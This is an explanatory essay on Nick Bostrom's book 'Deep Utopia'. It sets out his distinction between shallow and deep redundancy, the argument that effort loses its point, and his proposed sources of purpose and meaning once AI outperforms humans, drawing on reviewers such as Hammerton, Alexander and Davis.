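# Shallow and deep redundancy: Nick Bostrom on human purpose after AI

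## What is the difference between shallow and deep redundancy?

The philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished shallow from deep redundancy in *Deep Utopia* (2024), a book about the purpose of human life if artificial intelligence (AI) turned out very well. In shallow redundancy, machines do the work and the economy no longer needs human labour, but people still have plenty of worthwhile things to do outside paid work. In deep redundancy, nearly all human effort, even in leisure and family life, loses its practical point because technology gets the same results better or with no effort.

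A fitness instructor who loses the job because machines coach people better for less money is shallowly redundant. The instructor still has a good reason to run, because running improves fitness. Deep redundancy would remove that reason too. The philosopher Matthew Hammerton (2024) reports one of Bostrom's examples in *Deep Utopia*, a review of Bostrom's book of the same name. In the example, nanobots (robots too small to see) train people's bodies while they sleep. Neither the instructor nor the old clients would then have a practical reason to exercise, though they might still enjoy it.

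Hammerton uses the two terms for problems of purpose. Shallow redundancy is the problem of what to live for once machines have taken over occupational work, and deep redundancy is the problem of what to live for once AI could do almost anything better than a person could, including self-improvement. *New Book Summary*, from the website To Summarise, makes much the same distinction. Most discussion of AI and purpose stops at lost jobs, while Bostrom also considers shopping, exercising and learning, which people do partly for what they get out of them. Philosophers use "instrumental value" for the value a thing has because of what it brings about, and "intrinsic value" for the value it has for its own sake. Deep redundancy is a loss of instrumental value across the whole of life.

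### The book and what it assumes

Bostrom directed the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford University from its founding in 2005 until it closed in April 2024. In *Superintelligence* (2014), he examined how advanced AI might go wrong. In *Deep Utopia* (March 2024), he supposes instead that people develop superintelligence safely, govern it well and make good use of the wealth and technology that follow.

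In Clearer Thinking's *The path to utopia* (2024), Bostrom acknowledges to the podcast's host, Spencer Greenberg, that his book leaves aside three problems. The alignment problem is the technical task of getting AI systems to do what people want. The governance problem is the political task of keeping people from using obedient AI for war or oppression. The ethics of digital minds concerns which AI systems deserve moral consideration and how to make sure they get it. Bostrom thinks people should spend most of their time on getting safely to a good outcome, but he set these problems aside because he thought somebody should, at some point, ask what comes after them. The distinction between shallow and deep redundancy therefore applies to a future in which these problems have been solved, and a reader who thinks that future unlikely can still accept it.

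The book's form is unusual for philosophy. A fictional, older Bostrom gives a week of lectures with handouts and assigned readings, some of them allegories. Students interrupt him, and three friends who have gatecrashed the series discuss it afterwards at the public baths. Bostrom told Greenberg that he wanted to put readers in a position to think the questions through themselves, and that he had not built the book as a thesis followed by an argument for it. Hammerton likewise found that Bostrom tries out ideas in the book and hedges on several key questions, so much of what follows is more safely read as Bostrom's proposals than as settled doctrine.

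### The scale of utopias

A civilisation reaches technological maturity when it has nearly all the capabilities that are physically possible. A solved world is technologically mature and has governed itself well enough to overcome its practical problems, so a mature civilisation at war with itself would not count. In a plastic world, people can reshape bodies, minds and surroundings at will. Bostrom treats "solved" and "plastic" as separate concepts, though he expects both to describe the same distant future. In the post-instrumental condition, according to Bostrom's page for the book, "human efforts are not needed for any practical purpose". People who live in that condition are deeply redundant.

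*Nick Bostrom's Deep Utopia*, Daniel S. Smith's review on a Times of Israel blog, describes the book's five-stage scale of utopias. The first is a governance and cultural utopia, which has better institutions by feminist, Marxist or other standards. A post-scarcity utopia has abundant resources, but people must still work to use them. In a post-work utopia, nobody has to work. A post-instrumental utopia also removes the need for effort outside work. In a plastic utopia, people can also configure themselves however they like, including their mental states.

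Shallow redundancy arrives with the post-work stage and deep redundancy with the post-instrumental stage. Smith illustrates the difference with Bill Gates, who doesn't need a salary but still has to do much of the rest of what fills his day himself, such as brushing his teeth and going to the gym.

Reviewers do not all use the labels in the same way. The Economist's *If AI advances mean machines can do the work* uses "post-scarcity" for the scenario in which AI does all economically valuable work at almost no cost, which is the post-work stage on Smith's list. It also objects to the name, since land would stay scarce and people could spend much of their new wealth on housing. Scott Alexander, in *Book Review*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, reports Bostrom's observation that most utopian writing has described "shallow" utopias, where people still fall ill but get good free health care. This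 use of "shallow" is looser than in "shallow redundancy", which requires machines that can do nearly everyone's job.

### Endless wants and the demand for labour

One reason to doubt that people would run out of paid work is that they seem to want more however rich they become, so there should always be something to hire somebody for.

Bostrom accepts the premise but rejects the conclusion. In the conversation with Greenberg, he gives the example of two billionaires who each want to own the biggest yacht in the world. If one has a 200-metre yacht, the other builds a 210-metre one, the first has to extend his, and this can go on forever. No amount of economic growth can satisfy them both. The biggest yacht is a positional good, which means its value lies in having more or better than other people. Positional goods stay scarce even in a solved world, so Bostrom does not define a solved world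 as one in which everybody gets everything they want.

But a wish for a longer yacht creates a job only if hiring people is the most cost-effective way to build it. If AI does every part of the work better and more cheaply, the billionaire's extra spending goes to machines and their owners. Someone who wants more money then cannot earn it by working. Smith quotes the book: "With sufficiently advanced automation technology, capital becomes a substitute for labor."

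Economists' standard reply is the theory of comparative advantage, under which a worker who is worse at everything can still trade by specialising in whatever they are least bad at. That is true, but the theory doesn't guarantee that the resulting wage will cover the cost of staying alive. The Bayesian Investor blog's *Book review* (2024) of *Deep Utopia* describes a point at which robots understand the task better, work faster and cost less than feeding a human worker. Past that point, workers can still gain from trade, but their wages are too low to live on.

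In *Evolutionary Considerations Against a Plastic Utopia* (2025), the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel names control over other people as another thing that technology cannot give to everyone. Bostrom discusses both limits, but Schwitzgebel thinks he underplays them. He argues that with enough rivalry over rank and resources, the world would stay far from solved. He may well be right about the rivalry, but the rivals he imagines are superintelligences, so it does not follow that anyone would hire humans to take part.

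### Keynes's forecast

In his 1930 essay "Economic Possibilities for Our Grandchildren", the economist John Maynard Keynes predicted that a century later people would need to work only about 15 hours a week. According to Bostrom, Keynes extrapolated recent gains in productivity and expected people to be four to eight times richer.

People got the expected wealth but not most of the expected leisure. The Economist puts the average working week in rich countries at more than 60 hours in the late nineteenth century and fewer than 40 today. Bostrom roughly estimates that people work perhaps a quarter less than when Keynes wrote. Some of the gain went into longer childhoods and retirements, weekends, and sick and parental leave. Most went into consumption, much of it to keep up with the neighbours' cars and clothes. Bostrom told Greenberg that "greed has triumphed over sloth". In the 1970s, the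 economist Fred Hirsch had described how positional goods make up a larger share of what people want as their society gets richer, so they spend more time and money competing for them.

Keynes's miss is weak evidence at best that shallow redundancy will never arrive. He was wrong about what people would choose while employers still wanted them, and they chose to go on earning. In shallow redundancy they would not have that choice, however much they wanted more money, because nobody would pay them to work. Keynes wrote about the need to work, whereas Bostrom describes a change that would end "both the need and the opportunity for paid work", as quoted in Kirkus Reviews' review of *Deep Utopia*.

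### The road to full automation, and the jobs that might survive it

The effect on wages along the way is much less clear. The *Book review* reports Bostrom's view that automating most human labour, but not all of it, could push wages either up or down. If machines do nine tenths of a task cheaply, the last tenth becomes the bottleneck, and people who can do it may earn a great deal in a much richer economy. But everyone displaced from other work can compete to do that last tenth, which could lower wages. The review adds that mass unemployment might come much later than the automation of most present-day tasks. If so, full employment would be a poor guide to how close shallow redundancy was.

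Some economists doubt that mass unemployment is close. In BCG Henderson Institute's podcast episode *Deep Utopia with Nick Bostrom*, Philipp Carlsson-Szlezak, chief economist of the consultancy BCG, disagreed with Bostrom about the prospect; he thinks that the economic impact of technology has long lagged behind expectations. That is a reasonable objection to a forecast, but a weaker one to the conditional claim that if AI can do everything better and more cheaply, employers will have little reason to hire people.

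Even then Bostrom allows some exceptions. Customers sometimes care who does the work as well as how good the result is. They may want the worker to be conscious, or to have moral status, meaning that the worker's interests count for their own sake. In a 2025 interview with Johnathan Bi (*Transcript for Interview with Nick Bostrom*), he gave priests, prostitutes and politicians as examples of workers people might insist be human, even if a machine had all the same functional attributes. Professional chess looks like another case. The Economist points out that interest in the game has grown since IBM's computer Deep Blue defeated the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997.

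How safe these jobs are depends on what customers want in the worker. If they want consciousness or moral status, a machine that had it would qualify too, and the jobs would lose their protection once such machines arrived. Only a preference for a *human* as such would continue to protect them. A congregation may well have that preference about its priest, but it is harder to believe that people who phone a call centre do. Bostrom expects the exceptions to be few enough that the overall result would still be close to full unemployment.

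According to the *Book review*, income from capital and land could replace wages and provide luxury for everyone if things go well. Smith complains that Bostrom mostly neglects class relations, and doubts that the owners of the technology would share the proceeds with people in countries like Pakistan or Chad. This is a serious political objection, but Bostrom assumes good governance from the start and wants to examine the problem people would face once they were well provided for.

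### A culture of leisure

Such people lose the purpose they used to find in their jobs. Bostrom's answer is to bring people up for something other than work. In *AI and the meaning of life*, an article for The Independent, he told Anthony Cuthbertson that society needs a culture that "emphasises enjoyment and appreciation rather than usefulness and efficiency", and that the change would start with uprooting the school curriculum. Hammerton quotes the book's list of what such a culture would encourage, which includes hobbies, spirituality, the arts, sports, nature, food and conversation. Bostrom calls these "playgrounds for our souls". Keynes had seen the same need, and dreaded the age of leisure because people had been "trained too long to strive and not to enjoy".

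Bostrom also points out that society already has large groups without jobs whom nobody thinks of as failures. Children used to work, and retired people used to be rare. The *Book review* suggests that someone living in 1800 might have found the leisure of today's children and pensioners as hard to picture as mass leisure is now. The Economist adds other groups: aristocrats and bohemians, who enjoy the arts; monastics, who live within themselves; and athletes, who devote their lives to sport.

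These precedents show that a life without a job can be good, but they are less helpful for judging whether a whole society could live that way. The aristocrat had servants, the pensioner can look back on a career, and the monk follows a demanding rule that he believes matters a great deal. Children spend much of their time preparing to be useful later. Keynes looked at how the wealthy classes of his day spent their freedom and found the outlook "very depressing". But nobody had educated these people for leisure in Bostrom's sense, so their example is weak evidence against his view.

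Hammerton thinks this part of the book makes a valuable contribution to the debate about a post-work society, but Bostrom regards the problem it answers as "relatively superficial". A clerk who stops working and takes up gardening, Italian and the care of a grandchild is still making useful efforts. Nobody else can learn Italian on the clerk's behalf, and the grandchild benefits from the attention. Ginevra Davis, in Arena Magazine's *The Prophet of Doom Gets Positive*, reports Bostrom's finding that many pursuits people regard as intrinsically valuable also have a large instrumental component. Under shallow redundancy, these pursuits remain useful, so a hobby can replace a job. If a machine could make the clerk fluent in Italian overnight and look after the child better than any relative, taking up a hobby would do little to solve the problem.

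## Why would effort outside paid work lose its point?

Someone who could wake up fluent in Italian would have no practical reason to sit through a class. Bostrom thinks the same would happen to most of what people do with their free time. On Clearer Thinking, he described purpose as something worthwhile that a person has to work at for a while, using a range of abilities. At technological maturity there would be "shortcuts" to most such things, and it would be easier to ask an AI system. In numbered steps, the argument runs:

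1. Much of what people do in their free time aims at a result, such as a fit body or a well-kept garden.
2. At technological maturity, people can get results of this kind, at least as good, without the effort.
3. If a person can get a result at least as good without an effort, then effort aimed only at that result has no point.
4. So at technological maturity, free-time effort aimed only at such results has no point.

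Premise 1 is an observation about people's motives, and premise 2 is a prediction about technology. Premise 3 is a claim about value, so no invention could confirm or refute it.

The claim about value seems right in everyday cases. Nobody with a working tap walks to a well just to have water. A person could refuse a shortcut, such as the nanobots that train the body during sleep, and get fitter by running instead. But they would need a reason other than fitness, since the nanobots provide that too.

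The prediction about technology fails when the effort is part of the result. A helicopter can take someone to the top of Everest, as Scott Alexander points out in his *Book review*, but they won't have climbed it.

This argument applies only to activities people do solely for the result, and most people have several reasons for what they do. Deep redundancy is supposed to cover nearly all human effort, so Bostrom also has to show that, for most activities, little reason to do them remains once the result is available without effort.

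### Shopping, gardening, exercise and learning

The podcast host Russ Roberts, in *Purpose, Pleasure, and Meaning in a World Without Work*, asks whether anyone would bother to shop or go to the gym if an algorithm or a pill got better results. If a system knew a man's measurements and taste better than he did, it could deliver the right winter coat before he noticed his old one wearing out. He would have no practical reason to visit the shops, though he might still enjoy looking in the windows. Similarly, if a machine weeded the beds and pruned the roses, someone who gardened only for the view or the tomatoes would have no reason to continue, though someone who liked digging still would. Exercise would also lose its practical purpose if nanobots did the training, as would chores if machines did them.

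Learning is technically much harder to replace. Hammerton reports that Bostrom spends a five-page handout on whether AI-directed brain editing could add information and skills without study. In his interview with Bi, Bostrom said a machine would first have to read how a person's synapses (the connections between brain cells) are arranged, and there may be trillions of them. It would then have to interpret what they encode, work out how to add the new knowledge without damaging what is already there or changing the person's personality too much, and make all the physical changes. Bostrom calls this a task for mature superintelligence. Until then, he thinks the best methods are the traditional ones, such as reading, talking and meditating. Studying could therefore keep its practical point long after machines had taken over most jobs.

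Even if people could have knowledge installed, some might want to wait. Bostrom suggested to Bi that ignorance could become scarce, and that people with very long lives might save a few mysteries for later, like bottles of champagne from a good year. Installing an answer uses up the chance to discover it, so people who want to find things out, and not just know them, would still have a reason to study.

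### Parenting

Raising a child looks like the effort least likely to lose its point. Bostrom discusses it in two arguments, one about the quality of care and the other about time.

Cuthbertson quotes Bostrom's claim that a superintelligent AI could build a "perfect parent substitute". Even if children need parents with faults, the substitute could have whatever faults are good for a child, like the nanny "flawed in all the right ways" that Ginevra Davis describes in Arena Magazine. If the substitute would do better overall, parents who insist on doing the job themselves leave the child worse off, which is worse than weeding by hand, because that wastes only the gardener's effort.

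Davis says without qualification that every instance of "D.I.Y. parenting" would cause some harm. Bostrom is more careful, finding it "quite conceivable" that "you would in fact be slightly harming your child whenever you indulged" in it.

Bostrom accepts much of the objection that it matters who provides the care. Bi asked him to imagine a machine that was better than any parent at changing nappies, teaching and giving emotional support, and bet that most people still wouldn't hand over the role completely. Bostrom replied that relationships are one of the more plausible places where purpose might survive. If a robot took a parent's place and nobody could tell, someone else would still be playing the parent's role, and anyone who cares about truth in relationships could count that as a loss.

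This reply works well for a six-year-old who already loves her mother, but less well for a newborn, who has hardly any relationship to continue and could become attached to the machine from the first day. It also justifies only part of a parent's work, since a father could let the machine change the nappies and still read the bedtime story himself.

The argument about time holds even if no machine can match a parent. If raising a child takes twenty years, it fills a quarter of an eighty-year life but only a fiftieth of a thousand-year life. Someone could fill all thousand years by raising one child after another, but that would mean fifty children. Smith reports Bostrom's view that countries would have to control population together because land is finite. So parenting could not supply the purpose of a whole life that long, though it could still be well worth doing for the twenty years it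 takes.

### One runner's reasons

How much of an activity's point survives a shortcut depends on why the person does it. In an example that is not Bostrom's, a woman runs three mornings a week, often with friends, for six reasons. She lives in a plastic world, where technology can change her body and moods at will.

| Her reason | The shortcut | Does the reason survive? |
|---|---|---|
| Health | Nanobots condition her heart and muscles overnight | No |
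| Looks | Nanobots shape her body | No |
| Mood | An implant lifts her spirits | No, if she only wants to feel cheerful |
| Challenge | Nanobots let her hit any target time without training | Only if she rules the nanobots out |
| Company | An AI companion is better to talk to | Yes, if she wants these particular friends |
| Love of running | An implant gives her the sensation of running in bed | Yes, if she loves running and not just the sensation |

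Technology could remove the challenge from an activity. If a runner is trying to finish ten kilometres in under fifty minutes, nanobots could give her legs that let her do it on her first attempt, and she would have nothing left to try for. She could choose not to use them, as players of a game accept its rules, but she would then be keeping the difficulty for its own sake.

Company is a weak reason to run, and AI could weaken it further. Greenberg told Bostrom that a friend of his would still rather talk to him than to an AI about her problems, but that she didn't feel this way about all her friends. Bostrom answered that if AI became better at social companionship, people would lose one way of being useful to each other. The runner's friends might no longer need her advice or sympathy. She could still want to see them, but she could do that over coffee instead of on a run.

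Her love of running is the most durable of the six reasons. She would carry on, though perhaps less often, since on a wet November morning she may run more for her blood pressure than because she loves it. Somebody who runs only because a doctor recommended it would presumably stop.

### Activities people value for their own sake

Davis reads Bostrom as claiming that many of the activities people value for their own sake also rely on practical reasons, and lose their appeal when a person's presence no longer helps. This is a more modest claim than another possible reading, that technological maturity would make even activities valued for their own sake pointless.

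The argument supports Davis's reading. It concerns effort aimed only at a result, so it doesn't apply to anything a person would do whatever the result. In a passage of the book that Alexander quotes, Bostrom likewise says "the enjoyment value of a nice cup of tea" is "quite renewable". Cup number 162,330, drunk on a 200th birthday, may be worth no less than one drunk a century earlier. Drinking tea takes hardly any effort, so the passage shows only that he expects enjoyment to survive. But he also told Greenberg that people in utopia could still take part in intrinsically valuable activities. *New Book Summary* lists games, art and relationships among the things they could go on valuing for their own sake.

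Davis's reading still allows for serious losses, because some activities may be worth doing for their own sake only while they are also useful. A lifeboat volunteer may love the skill, the crew and the sea as well as saving lives. If machines had already rescued everyone, going out anyway would be a kind of pretence, and the volunteer might well stop loving it. The numbered steps don't establish this without a further premise, that the intrinsic value of certain activities depends on their usefulness. This premise is plausible for rescue and nursing, and perhaps for teaching, but much less so for running or playing the piano.

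Deep redundancy is best read as removing practical reasons for doing things while leaving other reasons in place, except those that depended on the practical ones. How much of ordinary life would then lose its point is partly an empirical question about what people care about, and most people have never had to find out. A runner, for example, can't easily tell how much she loves running while it also keeps her healthy.

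### Being outperformed and being redundant

A machine that does something better than a person makes the person's effort redundant only if it also provides what the person wanted from doing it themselves. Cars have been faster than people for more than a century, but people still jog for fitness because riding in a car doesn't make them fit. Nanobots that trained the body would remove that reason to jog.

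Chess, which has grown in popularity since Deep Blue beat Kasparov, shows the difference within a single activity. People who want to play chess don't get a game when two computers play each other. Somebody who only wants to know the best move in a difficult position can ask a computer, and has no practical reason to spend an evening working it out. The Economist gives e-sports (competitive video gaming) as another example. Computers can comfortably beat the human players, yet the industry's revenues are forecast to grow by 20% a year, to nearly $11 billion by 2032.

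Bostrom seems to accept the distinction. In *Interview with Nick Bostrom*, Max Raskin asked him how he felt about AI overtaking him as a writer. Bostrom replied that "all human skills will be surpassed". He thought people might all become like children again, making up games. Machines could help invent the games, unless people wanted to do that themselves too, but "the playing it seems we will have to do ourselves".

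The growth of chess is good evidence that people don't give up an activity just because a machine is better at it. It is weaker evidence about deep redundancy, because chess players can still improve only through practice. It isn't clear how many would keep studying openings if they could install a grandmaster's skill overnight.

### The exoskeleton

Bostrom also worries about what would happen if people lost all their practical reasons for effort at once. An insect's exoskeleton, he told Greenberg, "holds the squishy bits together and gives it shape". He thinks practical needs do the same for human souls. People have to earn the rent and brush their teeth, and everyone who has ever lived has faced such constraints. He asks whether people would become contented "pleasure blobs" without them, or whether something else would give their lives structure.

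Hardly anyone values brushing their teeth for its own sake, so on the step-by-step argument a machine that did it would be pure gain. On the exoskeleton comparison, though, people could gain from losing any single chore and still not gain from losing them all. Practical needs get people out of bed, make them deal with neighbours they would not have chosen, and force them to develop abilities they would otherwise neglect. So the runner could keep every activity she loves and still miss having to do things.

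This is a claim about human psychology, and it doesn't follow from the numbered steps. Bostrom puts it as a question, and there is no direct evidence for it because nobody has lived without practical needs. Comparing those needs to an insect's shell may also make people sound more fragile than they are. An insect would collapse without its shell because it has no bones, but people also have affections, habits and loyalties, which might be enough to hold a life together. However, these developed alongside practical needs, and it is hard to know how well they would sustain people without them.

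## What could still give a life value or purpose?

The simplest reply to deep redundancy is to change how people feel about it. In a plastic world, people could alter their own mental states, an ability Bostrom calls "autopotency". Anyone who felt useless could remove that feeling, or add a feeling of meaning. Alexander points out that people often call an MDMA trip or a mystical vision the most meaningful experience of their lives, and a mature civilisation could easily produce such states on demand.

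Bostrom illustrates the limit of this reply with Peer, a character in Greg Egan's 1994 novel *Permutation City*. A reviewer for the science fiction magazine Reactor describes Peer as a Copy (a person who exists as software) who persistently rewrites who he is. In the part Bostrom uses, as the writer Calum Chace recounts it, Peer has rewired his brain to love carving furniture legs, and he still exults in each perfect one after finishing more than a hundred thousand. Peer doesn't feel bored, but his life is still profoundly boring, because boringness is a feature of a life and doesn't depend on how the person living it feels.

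Boringness may matter even if nobody suffers from it. Most people would presumably refuse to swap lives with Peer, even if they knew they would enjoy it, so they must care about something besides enjoyment. A Goodreads reviewer named James describes Bostrom's idea of a "prosthesis" for boredom and compares it to a warning light, which would alert people that their lives had become monotonous without making them feel bad. Such a light would be useful only if monotony were worth avoiding for its own sake.

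People could also set the standard for an interesting life too high. On the strictest view James considers, a discovery counts only if nobody has made it before and it serves some further goal. A mature civilisation would eventually run out of such discoveries. But many people never make one, and their lives still seem worthwhile. In a passage Alexander quotes, Bostrom compares a life without further growth to "a living kaleidoscope", whose patterns keep changing while the rules stay the same, a variety that Peer's workshop lacks.

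### Pleasure and rich experience

Bostrom looks for things that would make a life in utopia good as well as pleasant. Cuthbertson reports in The Independent that Bostrom sets up "five rings of defence" against futility. They are pleasure, experience texture, autotelic activity (done for its own sake), artificial purpose and sociocultural entanglement.

On Clearer Thinking, Bostrom called raw pleasure "intellectually uninteresting and trite", but thought it might turn out to be the most important item on the list. He suspects that people who look down on it would change their minds if they tried what a mature civilisation could offer. They might, but people who tried heroin might also change their minds about it, and that wouldn't show that heroin was good for them. His better argument, which Alexander reports, is that artificial bliss disgusts people because its nearest equivalents today,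 such as drugs and pornography, are tawdry. Bostrom pictures the bad version as a junkie on a flea-infested mattress in a dark room. If the squalor, the illness and the neglected family were removed, the main remaining objection would be that the pleasure isn't about anything.

Experience texture, Bostrom's term for the content of an experience, meets that complaint. For example, someone might take pleasure in contemplating beauty, understanding a truth or admiring goodness. He notes that in some traditional ideas of heaven, the blessed similarly feel love and happiness because they contemplate God. Technology could deepen the experience by improving the person who has it. In Alexander's version, people could acquire the judgement of the literary critic Harold Bloom, then move on to art vastly better than Shakespeare's.

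Over a billion years, people might run out of art that interests them. Machines could make new works faster than anyone could look at them, but the number of importantly different works may be finite, though Bostrom is unsure. He suggests that whenever people ran out, they could adjust their criteria for what is interesting and learn to appreciate finer and finer distinctions.

That is uncomfortably close to what Peer did. If people keep changing their criteria until whatever is left meets them, they will stop feeling bored, but their lives may be as boring as before. The suggestion works only if there really are finer distinctions to appreciate. Chace quotes Bostrom's remark that, with enough aesthetic sensitivity, "a duck's beak can fascinate for weeks". Someone who keeps noticing new things about a duck's beak for weeks is better off than Peer, who would be just as delighted if every furniture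 leg were identical.

### Activities and made-up goals

Someone who only contemplates beautiful things is a spectator. Autotelic activities, which are done for their own sake, give people something to do, and most of these would remain under deep redundancy. Alexander's example is a stereotypical British aristocrat who reads the paper, walks the dog, plays snooker and ends the day with a Jane Austen novel. His life isn't thrilling, but he's probably happy, and nobody thinks that living this way is cheating.

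James found that he had to rely heavily on this defence. He had pictured utopia as playing video games and building Dyson spheres (vast structures that capture a star's energy) with his friends. But machines could build the sphere, and he could produce the mental state he wanted directly, so he would have to say that he just wanted to be doing something with his friends. He was more or less willing to say that, though he found pushing Sisyphus's boulder with them for ever much less appealing.

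Artificial purpose gives an activity a goal. Bostrom's example is golf, where the goal is to get a ball into 18 holes in sequence using only a golf club. If the goal were only to get the ball into the holes, the sensible method would be to carry it round and drop it in by hand. But the limit on the means is part of the goal, so a golfer who did this would fail to achieve it. People in utopia could set themselves goals with similar limits, such as climbing Everest without help from machines.

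Some people will object that these purposes are fake, because nobody needs the ball to be in the hole. Bostrom takes the objection seriously enough to look for more natural purposes. But the objection is weaker than it sounds, because many people already put a lot of effort into games and don't seem to feel cheated.

Alexander worries instead that sport would not survive full knowledge. Weightlifting is exciting partly because nobody completely understands what makes a lifter strong, so anyone might have a hidden talent or find a better way to train. He imagines a computer that knows each person's genes and ideal training regimen, and predicts exactly how much they will lift in two years. The few people with the best genes would then compete to follow their instructions most closely, and one might lose the gold medal by missing a session to attend a mother's funeral. Team games would be harder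 to predict, since a gust of wind can change the result, but spectators would know the precise odds. If people could also redesign their bodies, the richest competitor might buy the best one, and success would depend mostly on arguing over which advantages were unfair.

This is a good argument that elite competition would become dull, but a weaker one against artificial purpose. A woman who knows she will be able to lift 100 kilograms after two years of training still has to do the training. Most marathon runners already know they won't win, and many can predict their time to within a few minutes. Athletes could also agree not to consult the computer, which would be one more rule limiting the means they can use. Bostrom would probably approve, since he suggests saving some ignorance for later, like good champagne.

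### Places without the technology

Some climbers would find Everest pointless without a real risk of death. If nanobots will rescue any climber who falls, the climb isn't dangerous, and a promise not to call them may not help much when everyone knows they would come. Bostrom suggests places where utopia has been suspended, which Alexander calls "utopia-free zones". Alexander liked this suggestion more than anything else in the book and was sorry that Bostrom didn't develop it.

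The difficulty is what to do about a climber who falls into a crevasse, regrets taking the risk and begs for help. The danger was never quite real if rescuers come, but if they don't, they let someone die whom they could easily save. Alexander suggests that climbers might settle the matter beforehand, perhaps with a safe word, and asks whether the law should allow zones where no safe word applies. He adds that questions like this would keep politics going, which could also be a source of purpose.

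Zones would restore practical reasons as well as danger. Alexander wonders whether utopia could have its own Amish, who would do heavy farm work knowing that they would go hungry if the corn failed. Inside the zone, their work would be necessary. But a hungry farmer who could leave for a feast would be farming by choice, unlike a medieval peasant. To remove that difference, people would have to give up the right to leave or forget that there was anywhere else to go. Alexander suggests a version of forgetting in which someone lives as Napoleon for a century with little or no memory of utopia.

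### Purposes that come from other people

The last of the five defences, sociocultural entanglement, covers the ties that give people reasons to act for one another and for their communities. Bostrom thinks it would supply most of the natural purposes left in a solved world, meaning reasons to act that a person has not simply made up. He explained the idea to Greenberg with two people, A and B:

1. A wants B's wishes to be satisfied.
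2. B wishes that A would do a certain thing personally.
3. If a machine does it instead, B's wish is not satisfied.
4. So A can get what A wants only by doing the thing.

This differs from golf because A did not invent the goal. Golfers who lose interest can drop the goal without disappointing anyone, but B still has the wish even if A doesn't feel like acting on it.

People could also give each other purposes. In one of Alexander's examples, a person pledges to be sad unless a friend climbs Everest, so the friend has to climb it to spare them. In James's more drastic version, someone arranges to be dropped into lava unless a friend proves a theorem without AI. Arena Magazine's Davis calls such an arrangement a "gift of purpose". Alexander finds such solutions "a little gimmicky", and he's right about the Everest pledge. If the person has become sad only to give the friend something to do,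 the friend could reasonably tell them to stop being sad, and in a plastic world they could stop at once.

Bostrom admits the case of A and B is "a bit hokey" but thinks subtler versions are common. Greenberg offered the example of a wedding speech. An AI might write a better one, but the couple could still be disappointed if their friend had put no thought into it. They want to hear what the friend thinks of them, which only the friend can tell them, and they didn't invent this wish to keep the friend busy. Cuthbertson mentions a handmade gift, which expresses affection partly because the giver made it.

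Traditions can give people purpose in a similar way, except that the wish may belong to a whole community or to people who have died. Bostrom argues that a community would not keep up its tradition by having robots perform its rituals. Alexander adds that nobody can send a robot to fast for them on Yom Kippur. An atheist might honour a hard-working grandmother who wanted her descendants to remember her, since only they can fulfil that wish.

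Alexander doubts that religion would survive, though, if superintelligent people worked out which religion, if any, was true. If atheism was true, religious ritual would lose its point. If a particular faith was true, everyone would know exactly what each act of worship achieved, and going to church would be like filing a tax return. He also asks how people could pray when they had no unmet needs, or atone when they could edit the sinfulness out of themselves.

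Bostrom's questions about prayer and atonement are hard for any religion built around need and sin to answer. His comparison with taxes is less convincing, because plenty of believers today feel no doubt and don't seem to find worship empty. In the ideas of heaven he mentions, the blessed know that God exists and love him anyway. Some people also keep a fast or a feast because their family always has, and a proof of atheism would give them no reason to stop.

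A more serious threat to this defence is that people might stop wanting much from one another. Bostrom told Greenberg that AI companions could become very compelling, and that a generation brought up with them might regard the preference for human company as a hang-up. If a couple would be just as happy to hear a speech from a machine, they give their friend no reason to write one. Like parenting, such obligations might also take up too little of a very long life to give it purpose.

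They also wouldn't satisfy people who want to make a unique and important difference to many living people. Alexander doubts that deep utopia could offer that, but points out that most people don't make such a difference now.

### Quiet values

Bostrom expects people in a solved world to notice more reasons to act than they do today. He calls these reasons quiet or subtle values and compares them to stars, which are still there at noon but can't be seen because the sun is so much brighter. The need to earn a living, prevent pain and fight injustice now keeps people from noticing subtler reasons, such as honouring ancestors or giving one's life a beautiful shape. If the urgent needs were gone, people could become more attentive to the subtler reasons.

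Many of the quiet values are aesthetic in a broad sense. Bostrom notes that an artwork's significance often depends on who made it, why and how, as well as on the finished object. If people came to treat their lives as artworks, they would often have to do things themselves to express what they wanted to. He imagines days arranged so artfully that they become "little masterpieces all in themselves".

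James was only partly persuaded. He agreed that people should become more alert to what they really find valuable, but thought that "wasted motion is still just wasted motion". His objection points to an ambiguity in the comparison with stars, which are the same size by day and by night. If quiet values are like that, they may come to determine what people do because nothing more urgent competes with them, without being any weightier than before. A man may visit his grandfather's grave on a free Sunday, for example, when he would not have missed work to do it. But Bostrom also told Greenberg that the importance of these values would be "up-calibrated", which suggests that they would deserve more weight than they get now. The comparison doesn't support that, though he needs some such claim if these values are to fill the place of saving lives or raising children.

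### Does a meaningful life have to produce anything?

A person could have pleasure, games, friends and traditions and still ask what the point was. The answer depends partly on what makes a life meaningful. Subjectivists think a life has meaning if the person living it finds it meaningful. If they are right, Peer could have as much meaning as he liked by adjusting his brain. Chace notes that subjectivists might also have to approve of a life spent, in the legal scholar Richard Posner's words, "brawling, stealing, over-eating, drinking and sleeping late". Objectivists deny that finding a life meaningful is enough.

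Bostrom focuses on philosopher Thaddeus Metz's objectivist theory. According to Hammerton, Bostrom accepts that life in deep utopia would fall short by Metz's standard. Metz thinks that a meaningful life must be oriented towards the good in a way that produces value, and people whose effort was entirely redundant could not produce any. Bostrom replies that they could still be virtuous and love and appreciate the good around them. He adds that they would have better opportunities to do so than people have now, and asks why that shouldn't be enough.

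Everyday cases seem to support Metz. A man who admires famine relief workers all his life but never gives them a penny has not lived an especially meaningful life. But this is partly because he could have helped and didn't, and in a world without famine nobody could fault him for that. Metz could answer that the man would then be blameless but his life would still have less meaning than a relief worker's. That seems right to many people, and Bostrom's question doesn't by itself show that they are mistaken.

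Bostrom also has his own theory, "meaning as encompassing transcendental purpose". One reader's summary on Goodreads gives three conditions for a purpose to be the meaning of someone's life. It must be encompassing, which Chace explains as absorbing much of the person's time and energy. The person must have strong reason to embrace it, and that reason must come from outside their mundane existence. None of these conditions requires the person to produce anything of value.

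The theory is still fairly demanding. Golf could fill a golfer's whole life, but the reason to play would ordinarily come from within that life, so it would fail the third condition. A wedding speech is too small to be encompassing. Peer's carving takes up all his time, but he has no strong reason to do it beyond the way he has wired himself. A monk's devotion to God could meet all three conditions if God exists, and perhaps a lifelong commitment to a tradition or to the appreciation of beauty could too. So artificial purpose could give people plenty to do without making their lives meaningful in Bostrom's sense.

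Reviewers disagree about whose theory this is. Hammerton credits it to Bostrom, while Chace presents the demand for an encompassing, transcendental purpose as part of Metz's view. Hammerton is almost certainly right, because Metz's theory counts against a life that produces no value, while this theory was meant to allow for such a life. In his published work, Metz also uses a different test, which is whether people orient their reason towards the fundamental conditions of human existence.

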